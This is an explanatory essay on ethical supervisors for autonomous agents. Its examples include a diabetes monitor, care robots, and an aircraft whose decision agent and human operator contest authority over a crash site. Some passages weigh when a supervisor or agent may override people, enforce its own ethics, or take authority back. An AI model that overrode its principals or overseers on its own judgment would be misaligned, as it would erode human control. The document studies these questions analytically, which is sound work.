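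If the agent makes a plan in advance, a supervisor can judge the whole sequence before it starts. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft that works this way. A planner labels each plan with the principles it would break, such as avoiding collisions with people or following the Rules of the Air. ETHAN then ranks the plans by an ethical policy for that situation. Its developers verified that it chooses a plan that breaks a principle only if all the other plans are worse. This protects against a foreseeable trap, but only as far as the planner has predicted the consequences and labelled them correctly.

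#### The mechanical conscience

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a supervisor that measures how far an agent strays from its norms over a whole course of conduct. Each norm gives every action a number, which is negative if the action breaks the norm. The further below zero the number is, the more serious the violation. The deviation of an action is

Ψ = sum over all norms of (importance of the norm × size of the violation)

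so it is zero if the action breaks no norm. When the agent proposes an action, the supervisor replaces it with the action *u* that minimises

(distance between u and the proposed action)² + η × Ψ

The first term keeps the correction small, and η determines how strongly the supervisor enforces the norms. Unlike a veto, this method can produce a gradual correction, such as a slightly lower speed.

The supervisor can also leave a violation in place. Suppose a robot proposes to drive at 10 km/h where a norm of importance 1 sets a limit of 6 km/h. For speeds u above the limit, the formula becomes (u − 10)² + η(u − 6), which is smallest at u = 10 − η/2. If η is 4, the supervisor slows the robot only to 8 km/h, and it fully enforces the limit only if η is at least 8. A designer who wants an absolute prohibition needs either a large enough η or a separate veto.

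Batzorig and colleagues judge a sequence by adding up the agent's expected rewards over a number of future steps and subtracting the expected deviations. They also use the accumulated deviation, which they call mechanical guilt, as a signal that people can audit while the agent runs. For groups of agents, they include deviations that arise between pairs of agents or in the group as a whole.

The paper describes its test results as illustrative. It reports that agents with the mechanical conscience stayed within acceptable limits over whole runs in which conventional controllers drifted outside them, and that the method also reduced risks from interaction among agents. It leaves a comparison with recent safety methods for groups of learning agents to future work, so it is unclear whether its supervisor would do better than those methods.

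The method also doesn't automatically catch harmless steps that add up to harm. For a single agent, the total deviation is the sum of the deviations at each step, so it is zero if every step complies with every norm. In the case of the patient's details, the supervisor could flag the third message as a violation only if somebody had written a norm about the combination of details disclosed so far and the system kept a record of them.

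## Monitoring a person for their own good

In benevolent monitoring, a supervisor can't justify intervening by pointing to harm to others, because the person it watches is the one at risk. That person may fully understand the risk and still want to be left alone.

In their 2017 report, Boissier and colleagues built two formal models of the diabetes case. One is a diagram of states and events, and the other weighs arguments. In both models, the agent tells the physician when the patient eats sweets. However, the models take different values into account, and both results depend heavily on what the designers put in.

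### Values as resources in a Petri net

A Petri net is a diagram made of places, which stand for states or resources, and transitions, which stand for events. A place is active while it holds a token. A transition can happen only if every place leading into it holds a token, and it then removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places it leads to. For example, when the patient eats sweets, a token moves from "frustrated" to "happy".

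Boissier and colleagues also draw three values as places: keeping the patient's autonomy, protecting the patient's health and not lying. Each value starts with a token, and a decision that betrays the value uses the token up. Once the patient has eaten the sweets, the agent must choose one of three decisions:

| Decision | Values betrayed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Health, honesty | Nobody warns the patient, and the physician learns nothing |
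| Warn the patient but not the physician | Autonomy, honesty | The agent interferes with the patient's choice, and the physician learns nothing |
| Tell the physician but do not warn the patient | None | The agent leaves the patient alone and cannot know how the physician will react |

Telling the physician therefore looks best. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because the physician's response is uncertain, since the physician might do nothing and leave the patient happy.

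But the physician receives these reports to give advice. The agent can expect her to talk to the patient about the sweets, which is roughly what the agent would have done by warning the patient itself. In the model, a warning violates the patient's autonomy if the agent gives it, but carries no penalty if the agent prompts somebody else to give it.

The same feature appears in the team's model of the trolley problem, where an agent can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people to a side track with one. The model records no betrayed value when the agent diverts the trolley, because the person dies in the next event, not from the switching itself. Boissier and colleagues explain that a designer who wants to judge decisions by their consequences would have to attach the values to different transitions.

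The diagram also omits privacy, although the patient asks for it in one version of the case by Belloni and colleagues. If privacy were included as a fourth value, telling the physician would violate it.

The model also doesn't treat the agent's silence towards the patient as betraying any value. The honesty value covers only what the agent tells the physician, although the agent reports on the patient without his knowledge. Boissier and colleagues call this a lie by omission and ask whether the honesty value should also apply between the agent and the patient. If it did, and if privacy counted, telling the physician would betray two values, the same number as each alternative. The diagram would then give no reason to prefer any of the three decisions.

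A designer could add a fourth decision, to tell the physician and let the patient know. This would reduce the patient's privacy somewhat but deceive nobody. The published model excludes this option because the agent can either warn the patient or tell the physician, but not both.

Tokens also behave oddly when a situation repeats. If the agent warns the patient and he eats sweets again, the agent can only tell the physician. Boissier and colleagues justify this by the danger of a second lapse, but it also follows from how the tokens work. Doing nothing and warning the patient both require the honesty token, which the first warning used up. The agent must tell the physician this time because it didn't last time, which is hardly a moral reason. A token is also either present or absent, so one sweet and a week of overeating count the same.

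### Arguments for and against telling the physician

The other model uses an argumentation framework, which consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Suppose the diabetes monitor has two arguments:

- Tell the physician, because she needs to know what the patient eats.
- Keep quiet, because the patient has asked for secrecy.

The argument for telling the physician and the argument for keeping quiet attack each other, because the agent cannot do both. A stable set is a group of arguments that do not attack one another and together attack every argument outside the group. Each of these two arguments forms a stable set by itself, so the agent faces a dilemma. If the patient has withdrawn his request, that fact enters as a third argument, which attacks the argument for keeping quiet. The only stable set then contains the withdrawal and the argument for telling the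 physician, so the agent no longer faces a dilemma.

In Boissier and colleagues' framework, arguments can represent facts, possible actions, desires, norms, the betrayal or promotion of a value, and the importance of a value. Arguments can strengthen one another through support or weaken one another through attacks. An attack succeeds only if the attacker is at least as strong as its target, but facts and decisions always defeat an argument whose conditions they make false. A designer can favour one kind of argument from the start. A "hedonist" agent would begin by preferring its desires, though enough moral arguments could still outweigh them.

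The team gave the diabetes monitor these rules:

- If the patient eats sweets, he threatens his health.
- If the patient threatens his health and the physician does not know, the agent can inform her.
- If the patient asks for secrecy, the agent can promise it.
- The agent always wants the physician to know the patient's state.
- If the patient threatens his health, the agent must inform the physician.
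- Informing the physician betrays privacy.
- Promising secrecy and also informing the physician betrays honesty.
- Honesty is always important.
- Privacy is important if the patient does not threaten his health.

Boissier and colleagues first suppose that the patient eats sweets and asks for secrecy. They find one stable set, in which the agent informs the physician and does not promise secrecy. The agent can explain that its designers built it to inform her, and that it knows this betrays the patient's privacy but prefers not to betray honesty.

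They then suppose that the patient asks for secrecy but has eaten no sweets, and they list three stable sets for this case. In one, the agent promises secrecy and keeps quiet. In another, it informs the physician and makes no promise. In the third, it does neither and waits for the situation to change. They interpret this as a dilemma between privacy and honesty.

The last rule partly determines the verdict on the patient who eats sweets, because it makes privacy important only while he does not threaten his health. The model does not distinguish degrees of threat, so a single sweet removes privacy from the list of important values. A designer could instead make privacy important unless the patient is in serious danger. The agent would then have to weigh privacy in the case the model was meant to explore.

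The rule about sweets is also wrong for some patients. People who take insulin sometimes need to eat sugar quickly because their blood sugar has fallen dangerously low, and a monitor with this rule would report them for eating it.

"Honesty" also means something different in each model. In the Petri net, the agent is dishonest if it does not tell the physician. In the argumentation model, it is dishonest only if it promises the patient secrecy and then informs the physician. Staying silent towards the physician does not count as a lie. The agent can also ignore the patient's request and report him without notice, since it has made no promise. Neither model requires the agent to be honest with both people.

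### Whether the stable sets follow from the definitions

The three sets for the patient who has eaten no sweets do not fit the model's own definitions, because they all include the claim that he is eating a sweet, which is false in this situation. Removing that claim changes no decision and may correct a mistake.

A larger problem is that the set in which the agent informs the physician relies on contradictory conditions. The agent can inform the physician only if the patient threatens his health, but the set also contains the argument that privacy is important, which holds only if he does not. Since the patient has eaten no sweets, the agent has nothing to report, and the set should be removed.

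Both remaining sets leave the physician uninformed, so the agent no longer faces the dilemma Boissier and colleagues describe between informing her and keeping the secret. At most, it still has to decide whether to promise secrecy.

The case of the patient who eats sweets also has a problem. Under the written definitions, the argument that informing the physician betrays privacy attacks the argument for informing her. The published strengths are 0.5 for the privacy argument and −0.09 for informing, so the attack should succeed and no stable set should contain both arguments, but the published set does. Nothing in the model attacks the privacy argument, so an agent that strictly applied the definitions could never inform the physician.

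This happens because the rule about when privacy is important can support the objection but cannot cancel it when privacy is unimportant. A designer could repair the model by counting a betrayal only if the betrayed value is important in the situation. The agent would then inform the physician whenever the patient threatened his health, as the team intended, and at no other time. The decision would depend entirely on the rule that any sweets threaten his health, and the other arguments would only help explain the decision.

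Boissier and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept and note that a designer could write the rules differently. Others can find mistakes in the model because every step is written down, but its own designers misjudged what followed from it, even though it has fewer than twenty arguments.

### When to remind a patient and when to notify somebody

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Anderson worked on a milder form of the same conflict. Their system EthEl decides when to remind a patient to take medication and, if the patient refuses, when to notify an overseer such as a doctor. In Scientific American, they describe a robot that uses an ethical principle to decide how often to give reminders.

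The system balances three duties: to help the patient benefit from the medication, to prevent the harm a missed dose may cause, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning it binds the agent unless another duty outweighs it in the situation. A reminder interferes little with autonomy, while notifying a doctor interferes more.

Dennis and Fisher explain how the Andersons' later system, GenEth, learns the balance between the duties from professional ethicists instead of having it set by hand. The ethicists decide what should happen in a series of example cases. To compare two actions, the system scores each one on every duty and subtracts one action's scores from the other's. From the examples, it learns a principle that specifies which combinations of differences make one action preferable. It can then justify a choice by stating how the two actions compared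 on each duty and which part of the principle applied.

As a simplified example, suppose the system has learned to notify a patient's doctor once, on the duty to prevent harm, notifying her scores at least 2 points better than waiting, however much this reduces the patient's autonomy. If each hour without a heart drug adds half a point of harm, the system will notify the doctor after four hours. If skipping a vitamin pill never adds more than 1 point, the system will never notify her, no matter how often the patient refuses the pill.

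This approach suits the diabetes case better than a rule that treats every sweet as a threat, because the decision can depend on how large the harm is and how long it takes to develop. But a small error in the scores can matter. In the example, the doctor who estimates half a point of harm per hour effectively decides that the patient may refuse for four hours.

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, extended the approach to a simulated robot and a real one that care for older people. The robot chooses among six actions, including charging its battery, reminding a patient and notifying an overseer. Dennis and Fisher list its duties as honouring commitments, staying ready for work, minimising harm, maximising good, minimising the time without interaction, respecting autonomy and preventing the patient from staying immobile too long.

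Neither privacy nor honesty is a separate duty on this list. When the robot notifies an overseer, the loss of privacy can count only as a loss of autonomy or as a harm. But losing privacy is different from losing autonomy. A patient who successfully refuses a pill keeps control over the treatment, but loses control over who knows about the refusal if the robot reports it. The method could include privacy. Dennis and Fisher illustrate this with a region of scores where an action is preferable because it is slightly safer, although it is much worse for privacy. Ethicists who valued privacy more could use examples to teach the system the opposite preference.

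### A governor for patients and their caregivers

In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin describe a robot that watches a patient with Parkinson's disease and their caregiver, and is meant to step in when either person's dignity is under threat. Parkinson's can take away control of the facial muscles, leaving the patient with a blank expression. Caregivers may misread this as coldness or lack of interest, and may then give worse care.

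It uses microphones, cameras and a pressure sensor in the patient's seat, and checks what they detect against six rules:

| Rule | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient speaks well above their average volume for too long |
| No foul language | The patient uses too many offensive words |
| No interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, except for sounds of agreement such as "uh-huh" |
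| No withdrawal | The patient stays too quiet for too long |
| Stay in the session | The patient leaves the seat for too long |
| Stay safe | The patient or the caregiver may be at risk |

Arkin's military governor could only permit or forbid an attack, but this one has to choose something to say or do. For example, if the patient yells, the robot may turn its head towards them and suggest calming down. If they leave, it asks them to come back and continue. Safety takes priority over the other rules, and the robot is not supposed to repeat an intervention that has just failed.

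Five of the six rules apply only to the patient. A caregiver who yells, swears or talks over the patient breaks none of them, although the project began as a response to caregivers who misjudge patients. The rules on anger come partly from a substance abuse treatment manual, which was written for a different relationship. An expert who reviewed the rules for Shim and Arkin warned that the robot's interventions must not blame patients, and the team revised them. The revision made the wording gentler but didn't change whom the robot corrects.

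The rules may also misclassify symptoms as misconduct. Parkinson's disease often weakens the voice, so a system that measures volume may classify a fully engaged patient as withdrawn. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots could act as ethical mediators between patients and caregivers*, the governor also uses face tracking. The tracking may show that someone has turned away, but the disease makes the patient's expressions hard to interpret.

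The rule about staying is the clearest case of paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. Shim and Arkin describe staying until the session ends as the patient's obligation, but a competent adult can normally walk out of therapy. The robot only asks the patient to return, so the patient can still leave, but it treats a legitimate decision as a violation to be corrected. It could instead ask whether the patient wants to end the session and, if so, tell the caregiver.

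To evaluate the governor, the researchers recorded videos of a humanoid robot intervening and interviewed people aged 60 or over about them, according to the project page *Intervening Ethical Governor*. Such interviews can show whether an intervention looks appropriate to people of the patients' age, but not whether it helps a particular patient and caregiver understand each other. Pettinati and Arkin's later work, *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, addresses the problem that caregivers sometimes stigmatise patients. It describes a robot that identifies trouble in the relationship before choosing an intervention, which is closer to the project's original concern than a rule against leaving one's seat.

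### Whether a monitor may override a competent patient

A patient is competent if they can understand the relevant facts, weigh them and make a decision. The usual position in healthcare is that a competent patient may refuse treatment even if refusal is harmful. According to *Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023), the International Council of Nurses' code requires nurses to give patients the information they need to decide, respect their choices and not try to act against their will, but also to consider whether an impairment has affected the decision.

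Dennis and Fisher apply a similar idea to a robot in the home of a smoker. People may smoke in their own homes, but society tries to make sure they know the risks. The robot might therefore check that the owner knows the dangers and then let them smoke. Some ethicists who study care robots go further and rank the user's autonomy above safety.

A diabetes monitor modelled on this robot would tell the patient what the sweets may do to his blood sugar and do nothing more. The best argument against this is that telling his physician would not force treatment on him, since she can only give advice, which he is free to ignore. Without the report, she may also see high blood sugar, believe he is following his diet, and prescribe more insulin, which could be dangerous on days when he eats no sweets. His right to refuse treatment does not obviously include a right to let her prescribe based on false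 information.

This argument justifies correcting the false information, but not necessarily reporting everything the patient did. The monitor could tell the physician that the week's readings are unusual and that she should speak to the patient before changing the dose. She would then know enough to avoid the mistake, and the patient could decide how much to explain. A monitor that can only report everything or stay silent will override the patient more often than it needs to.

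#### Consent given in advance

A patient may have signed up for the monitor because he expected to be tempted. On this view, the monitor respects his considered wish when it reports the sweets, like a friend who keeps someone's car keys after a party because they asked him to beforehand.

But people can change their minds. *Using consentless practices on medical wards* discusses what hospital staff do when a patient cannot give valid consent. They may rely on the patient's earlier preferences, or decide as they think the patient would have decided, which is called substituted judgement. The study notes that these methods are considered ethically inferior to present consent. If an earlier preference is only a substitute for a present one, it can hardly outweigh a competent patient's present refusal.

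The reply to this objection is that an arrangement that binds nobody would be useless to someone who wants protection from temptation. This is fair, but it only supports holding the patient to what he actually agreed to. A patient who agrees to monitoring has not necessarily agreed to be reported even if he asks not to be. A designer can ask him separately which events the monitor may report, who receives the report, and whether he can cancel it immediately. He might choose a rule that lets him end the monitoring at any time but makes him wait until the next day to suppress the report of a dangerous reading.

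In the diabetes case, the patient wants to eat sweets "for once". He is asking for an exception and gives no sign that he wants to end the arrangement. The monitor can therefore reasonably ask him which he means and remind him what he agreed to. If he never agreed to reports against his will, his earlier consent doesn't authorize the monitor to send one now.

#### Severity and reversibility

The case for overriding a patient is stronger when the harm is serious and permanent. A portion of sweets may raise a diabetic patient's blood sugar for a few hours, but stopping insulin can kill him within days. A principle that treats both choices alike will be too strict about the sweets or too lenient about the insulin.

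It also matters whether the intervention can be undone. If the monitor keeps the secret for now, it can still report it later, but it cannot take back a report once the physician has read it. Unless waiting could cause serious harm, this is a reason to begin by warning the patient or asking them a question.

The opposing argument is that small harms accumulate. Each portion of sweets may be trivial, but years of high blood sugar can damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves. The monitor could track the patient's average blood sugar over several months and tell the physician when it crosses a limit the patient knows in advance. It would not need to judge or report each portion.

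If the patient is competent, the severity of the harm isn't enough to decide whether the monitor should override them. Competent adults may refuse surgery that would save their lives, and many people would defend that right because the decision is so important to the person who makes it. A monitor will override some of these refusals if its designer weighs lost autonomy against harm, but none of them if the designer treats autonomy as a limit on what the monitor may do. The designer can't use the formulas in the models above to choose between these approaches, because each formula already assumes one of them.

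#### Impaired judgement

An override is easier to justify if the patient can't currently make the decision. For example, very low blood sugar can make a person with diabetes confused and irritable, and they may refuse the sugar that would help. A monitor that called for help anyway would protect them, and they would probably be grateful twenty minutes later, when they could think clearly again.

A supervisor may wrongly treat disagreement as evidence of impairment. Anyone who refuses beneficial treatment can look irrational to an agent whose task is to protect health. The monitor therefore needs evidence that is independent of the refusal. A very low blood sugar reading or confused speech would count, but a wish for sweets would not.

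An impairment rarely affects every decision. A patient with mild dementia may be unable to manage insulin doses but still able to decide who reads their health record. If the impairment passes, the monitor no longer has a justification for deciding on the patient's behalf, so it should return the decision to the patient and explain what it did in the meantime.

#### The loss of candour

The patient himself told the diabetes monitor about the sweets. If it reports him, he may not tell it next time, and then it can neither warn him nor report the problem. Overriding his wish for secrecy can therefore harm his health as well as his privacy.

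Suppose a patient has 20 lapses a month, 2 of them dangerous, and mentions the same share of dangerous lapses as of harmless ones. The shares for each policy are invented for illustration.

| Policy | Lapses the patient mentions | Dangerous lapses the monitor hears about | Dangerous lapses the physician learns about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report nothing | 100% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Report only dangerous lapses | 80% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
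| Report every lapse | 30% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The physician learns most about dangerous lapses from a monitor that reports selectively, less from one that reports everything, and least from one that reports nothing. The patient might hide dangerous lapses in particular if he knows that the monitor reports them. The physician would still learn more from selective reporting than from full reporting as long as the patient mentioned over 30% of the dangerous lapses.

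A continuous glucose sensor weakens this argument, since it measures blood sugar whether or not the patient is candid. But the patient can take the sensor off, and the sensor doesn't show why a reading is high. The cause could be sweets, a missed dose or an infection, and often only the patient knows which.

If the monitor reports secretly, the patient has no reason to hide anything until the physician mentions the sweets. The patient will then learn that the monitor reported him and hid this from him, and he may trust it less than if it had reported openly from the start. The monitor therefore has a practical reason to be honest with the patient, in addition to the moral one that the Petri net leaves out.

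### How people judge robots that override a refusal

Researchers have asked the public to judge such conflicts, though the experiments described here concern medication, not reports to a physician. Soares and colleagues recruited 841 volunteers and analysed responses from the 524 who answered enough questions and passed an attention check. Most came from Brazil or Portugal.

Each participant read one of eight versions of a story set in 2035. Lena, either a human nurse or a nursing robot, provides home care for a woman who is physically ill but has no cognitive problems. The patient refuses an unpleasant medication. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harms of not taking it. She then either respects the refusal or says that she does not accept it and that the patient will have to take the medication. Participants rated Lena on scales from 1 to 7.

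| Rating | Lena respects the refusal | Lena rejects the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptability | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

The participants found it more acceptable to respect the refusal, and this hardly depended on whether Lena was a human or a robot. They rated the robot's decision 5.07 when it respected the refusal and 4.54 when it did not. The decision affected ratings of warmth most, explaining about 25% of the variation that remained after the other factors, compared with about 8% for acceptability and 1% to 2% for competence and trustworthiness.

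The participants thought it less acceptable to reject the refusal, but found the Lena who did so slightly more competent and trustworthy. A company that chose its monitor's behaviour by asking people how much they trust it could end up with a monitor that overrides patients. Even the lower acceptability rating of 4.54 is above the middle of the scale, which suggests that many people do not find this kind of pressure outrageous.

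Soares and colleagues also found that participants held the human nurse more responsible for her decision than the robot (4.44 versus 3.30), whether or not she respected the refusal. A hospital could benefit from that difference by letting a robot make an unpopular decision that a nurse would have to answer for. Participants did not rate the people behind the robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would assign the rest of the responsibility to those people or to no one.

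Whether Lena explained the benefits or the harms made no general difference to any of the five ratings, although when she insisted on the medication, she seemed more trustworthy if she talked about its benefits. The experiment did not test whether either explanation would persuade a patient.

Soares and colleagues adapted their story from six earlier studies by Laakasuo and colleagues, in which a superior orders the agent to medicate the patient by force. When the agent disobeyed and respected the patient's autonomy, people accepted the human and the robot equally. When the agent used force, they judged the robot more harshly. In the later experiment, where Lena only insisted, they judged the robot no more harshly than the human. The stories differ in other ways too, but people may well object to a robot that forces medication on a patient while tolerating one that only argues.

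A monitor that reports a patient neither forces nor insists, so studies of force or insistence are weak evidence about the betrayal of a secret. In one of Malle and colleagues' experiments on trolley dilemmas, people blamed a robot more than a human for doing nothing while others died. If this carried over to healthcare, the public might blame a monitor for keeping a patient's secret but forgive a nurse who did the same. It may not carry over, because the diabetic patient chose the risk and the victims in the trolley dilemmas did not.

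These judgements also come from onlookers who read a short story. Only 11.5% of Soares and colleagues' participants reported needing healthcare assistance themselves. People who live with a monitor every day might value secrecy more than those who imagine one for fifteen minutes, or come to value the protection more. To find out, researchers would have to ask monitored patients for their views before and after a report, and check whether they still told the monitor what they ate.

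## When the supervisor and the supervised agent disagree

A supervised agent may have ethical reasons of its own for the action its supervisor objects to. To decide which of them should give way, we first need to know what they disagree about. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) contains a case that can illustrate three things they might disagree about. A house with cameras and air sensors detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, where the drug is illegal. The house can do nothing, tell only the parents, or tell the police as well. Suppose the agent that runs the house wants to tell only the parents, but its supervisor wants it to tell the police too.

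The supervisor and the supervised agent may disagree about the facts. The house may believe the teenager takes the drug for a medical condition, while the supervisor thinks the teenager takes it for fun. A prescription would settle the matter. The supervisor should ask what the house knows before it argues about anything else.

They may instead agree that the use is medical but disagree about whether the ban covers medical use. More evidence about the teenager won't help. Someone with the authority to interpret the rule must decide, such as a court or, for a company's code, the office that wrote it. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) uses "normative conflict" for a disagreement about how to classify a situation, such as whether something counts as blasphemy. It uses "moral dilemma" for a conflict between obligations, and notes that a normative conflict can lead to a moral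 dilemma, since a party that sees blasphemy may conclude that it must call the police.

Finally, they may agree that the use is recreational and illegal, but the house puts the family's privacy first and the supervisor puts the law first. To resolve a disagreement about values, somebody has to choose which value takes priority, or at least who decides.

### Who holds authority over a failing aircraft

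ETHICAA's aircraft case is a disagreement about values in which one party may not know the other's reasons. Boissier and colleagues model the choice between the outpost, where the operator's relatives are, and the village as a Petri net, as they did with the diabetes case. The events run as follows:

1. The failure moves the aircraft from cruising into an emergency mode.
2. The operator and the aircraft's decision agent each choose the outpost, the village or no action.
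3. Each plans its choice in detail and explains it to the other.
4. Only the party that holds authority can carry out the crash.

The diagram contains two values. Only the operator holds "spare relatives". Both the operator and the agent hold "minimise civil casualties", each with a separate token, so the diagram shows which of them has betrayed it. Another token marks who currently holds authority.

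In the run that Boissier and colleagues describe, the operator wants to save the relatives and chooses the village as the crash site, which uses up the operator's token for civil casualties. The agent chooses the outpost and keeps its own token. The agent holds authority, so its choice would normally take effect, but Boissier and colleagues suppose that the operator has the right to take authority back. The operator does so, the authority token becomes the operator's, and the aircraft crashes on the village.

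The value tokens record what each party decided, regardless of the outcome. If the agent had kept authority, the operator would still have lost the token for civil casualties, even though the aircraft would have missed the village. Boissier and colleagues therefore tie accountability to authority. The crash is the action of whoever had the power to carry it out, and it would be unfair to blame the agent for a crash it opposed and could not prevent. An investigator would need the value tokens to see what each party chose and the authority token to see whose choice took effect.

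Under this way of assigning accountability, an agent that hands over authority is no longer accountable for the result, even if it knows exactly what the other party will do. A designer could close this loophole by treating the handover itself as an action that can betray a value.

The diagram allows authority to pass in either direction, but Boissier and colleagues leave open who may transfer it. If the operator and the agent both had that right, nothing in the diagram would stop them from taking authority back from each other until the aircraft crashed. Someone therefore has to decide in advance who has the final say. This is usually the human operator, but in this case the operator puts a private value above one that both parties share. An institution could require operators to give up authority when their own relatives are at risk.

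The agent may not know about the relatives. Belloni and colleagues point out that the operator may act on personal factors unknown to the agent, and ask whether the agent should explain the conflict and negotiate. To the agent, an operator who chooses the village might be protecting somebody or might have heard by radio that the villagers have left. If the operator has to give a reason, the agent can check a claim about an evacuation, or at least record it for an investigator.

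The model makes inaction look better than it is. If neither party acts, the aircraft stays in emergency mode, its next state is unknown, and neither value is betrayed. But a failing aircraft will come down somewhere, so a designer should not treat the unused tokens as a reason to wait.

### A confidence between personal assistants

In the personal-assistant model, the only power at stake in the disagreement is the power to reveal information. Assistants A, B and C are arranging a meeting. C proposes a time when A plans to go to the gym, and A tells the others that it has a class. While C looks for another time, A confides the truth to B. The new time doesn't suit B, who can either accept it and keep the secret, or tell C about the gym and accept the original time.

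B has discovered a colleague's lie and must choose between loyalty to A and honesty towards C. In the run that Boissier and colleagues show, B tells C, betraying A's privacy, because B prefers the original time. The report serves honesty only incidentally. The model treats B's own preferences as a value alongside honesty and privacy, and B's silence doesn't count as a lie, although the diabetes monitor's silence did.

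A supervisor that gains from reporting somebody has a reason to find the report justified. B could reduce this problem by asking A to correct the lie and telling C only if A refuses. The model doesn't include this option, which would let A correct the lie without anybody breaking a confidence.

### Four policies for the supervisor

A designer can give a supervisor one of four policies for disagreements:

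- enforce its own ethics;
- enforce only the institution's code;
- yield to the agent closer to the case;
- escalate to a person or a higher authority.

#### Enforcing its own ethics

A supervisor that enforces its own ethics can stop an agent from obeying a bad order, even when the institution's flawed rules permit it. For example, it could stop an autonomous aircraft from obeying an order to fire on a group that includes civilians.

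But somebody also chooses the supervisor's ethics. In the aircraft case, a supervisor that ranked personal loyalty above the number of casualties would side with the operator, and one with the opposite ranking would side with the agent. Two supervisors from different manufacturers could give the same agent opposite orders, and the agent couldn't know in advance which actions they would allow.

Even when a question has a right answer, a supervisor that is usually right will be wrong in many of its disagreements with the agent. Suppose the supervisor judges 90% of cases correctly and the agent 80%, each case has only two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 260 times. The supervisor will be right in 180 of these and the agent in 80, or about 31%.

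Suppose also that a human reviewer is right in 95% of the disagreements.

| Policy | Wrong outcomes in 1,000 cases | Cases for human review |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's verdict stands | 100 | 0 |
| The agent's verdict stands | 200 | 0 |
| A person decides every disagreement | 33 | 260 |

Each total includes 20 cases in which the supervisor and the agent make the same mistake, so there is no disagreement to alert anyone. The reviewer's figure may be too high, because cases on which the two agents disagree are probably harder than average. If the reviewer were right in only 69% of them, escalation would do no better than letting the supervisor decide, and it would take longer.

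This arithmetic applies to disagreements about facts and about rules whose meaning is settled. In a disagreement about values, the 90% and 80% figures would have no clear meaning, because the parties disagree about what counts as a correct answer.

#### Enforcing only the institution's code

A code that both agents know gives the supervised agent a fair way to object. Even if the agent doesn't share the supervisor's values, it can argue that the code permits its action. In the aircraft case, a code could resolve the conflict before any flight by stating that civilian lives come before personal ties.

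The policy fails where the code has a gap. If the code's writers never considered an operator with relatives at a crash site, the supervisor has no instruction to enforce. It has to stay out of the matter, escalate it or fill the gap with its own ethics. The code can also be wrong, in which case the supervisor will enforce the mistake consistently. A fixed minimum standard, like the Superego agent's ethical floor, limits the damage from a bad code, but somebody wrote that standard too, so it can also have gaps or mistakes.

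#### Yielding to the agent closer to the case

The supervised agent often knows things about a case that its supervisor doesn't. A care robot in the room can see that a patient is in pain, while a supervisor reading its log sees only that the robot interrupted the exercises. If the supervisor defers to the agent on such points, it avoids many false alarms.

An agent close to a situation can also have a stake in the result. The aircraft's operator is closest to the relatives, and that closeness causes the conflict. An agent that has misbehaved can claim to know something that excuses it. The supervisor therefore has the most reason to yield when someone can check the agent's claim later and undo the action if the claim is false. It has little reason to yield on a question of values, because knowing more about a patient's pain doesn't show how much privacy matters.

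#### Escalating the decision

Escalation suits disagreements about rules, which the people who wrote the rules can often settle, and disagreements about values, which somebody with recognised authority should decide. It needs somebody who is available and has time to understand the case, and the operators of a falling aircraft don't have that time.

While the supervisor waits for an answer, it has to hold the action or let it proceed, and that choice can matter as much as the answer. Holding a payment overnight does little harm, but holding an ambulance may kill someone. A designer who chooses escalation must therefore also choose a default for each kind of action.

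None of the four policies works for every disagreement, but a designer can combine them according to what the disagreement is about. The supervisor can yield on facts that somebody can check later, ask the code's authors what an unclear rule means, and apply the code's ranking of values if it has one. If the code has no ranking, the supervisor can escalate. It can use its own ethics only to decide whether to take part in something seriously wrong, because refusing to help imposes less on others than taking control.

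### Settling stakeholders' conflicts by argument

An institution's code is hard to write when several institutions have a claim on the same agent. The house with the marijuana smoke answers to a family, to the laws of the region and, in some respects, to its manufacturer. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre proposed an architecture for such cases, named after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience. Each stakeholder has an avatar inside the agent that supplies the stakeholder's norms. A reasoning engine turns the norms into arguments, finds which arguments can be accepted together and recommends an action.

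In the marijuana case, the engine builds five arguments:

| Argument | Source | Values it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the parents, and therefore not the police | Parents | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| Tell the police, because a minor's smoking is illegal | Law | Health, legality |
| Do not report customers to the police unless the law requires it | Manufacturer | Good to consumers, privacy |
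| If the use is medical, it does not follow that it is illegal | Child | None |
| The use is recreational | Observation | None |

The last two arguments have no values because they concern what is true and whether a rule applies. The observation defeats the child's argument, which depends on the use being medical. The argument for calling the police conflicts with the parents' and the manufacturer's arguments.

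The engine then looks for groups of arguments that do not attack one another, that counter every attack on their members, and that cannot grow without losing these properties. It finds two, and both include the observation. One also contains the law's argument, and in that case the house calls the police. The other contains the arguments of the parents and the manufacturer, and in that case the house does not call them.

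To choose between them, Liao and colleagues assume a ranking of values: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health, from highest to lowest. They consider two ways to apply it to whole groups:

- Under the democratic principle, one group is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other group, it has a value that ranks at least as high.
- Under the elitist principle, one group is at least as good as another if the other group contains some value that none of its own values ranks below.

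The democratic principle favours calling the police, because the group for calling the police serves legality, which outranks every value the other group serves. The elitist principle gives a tie. Both groups serve health, the lowest value, so each is at least as good as the other.

The result also depends on the ranking. If responsibility and legality swap places, the democratic principle favours telling the parents and not the police. If the observation shows that the use is medical, the engine needs no ranking, because the child's argument survives and defeats the argument for calling the police. Argument can thus resolve the disagreement about facts, but the outcome of a disagreement about values depends on a ranking that somebody supplied from outside.

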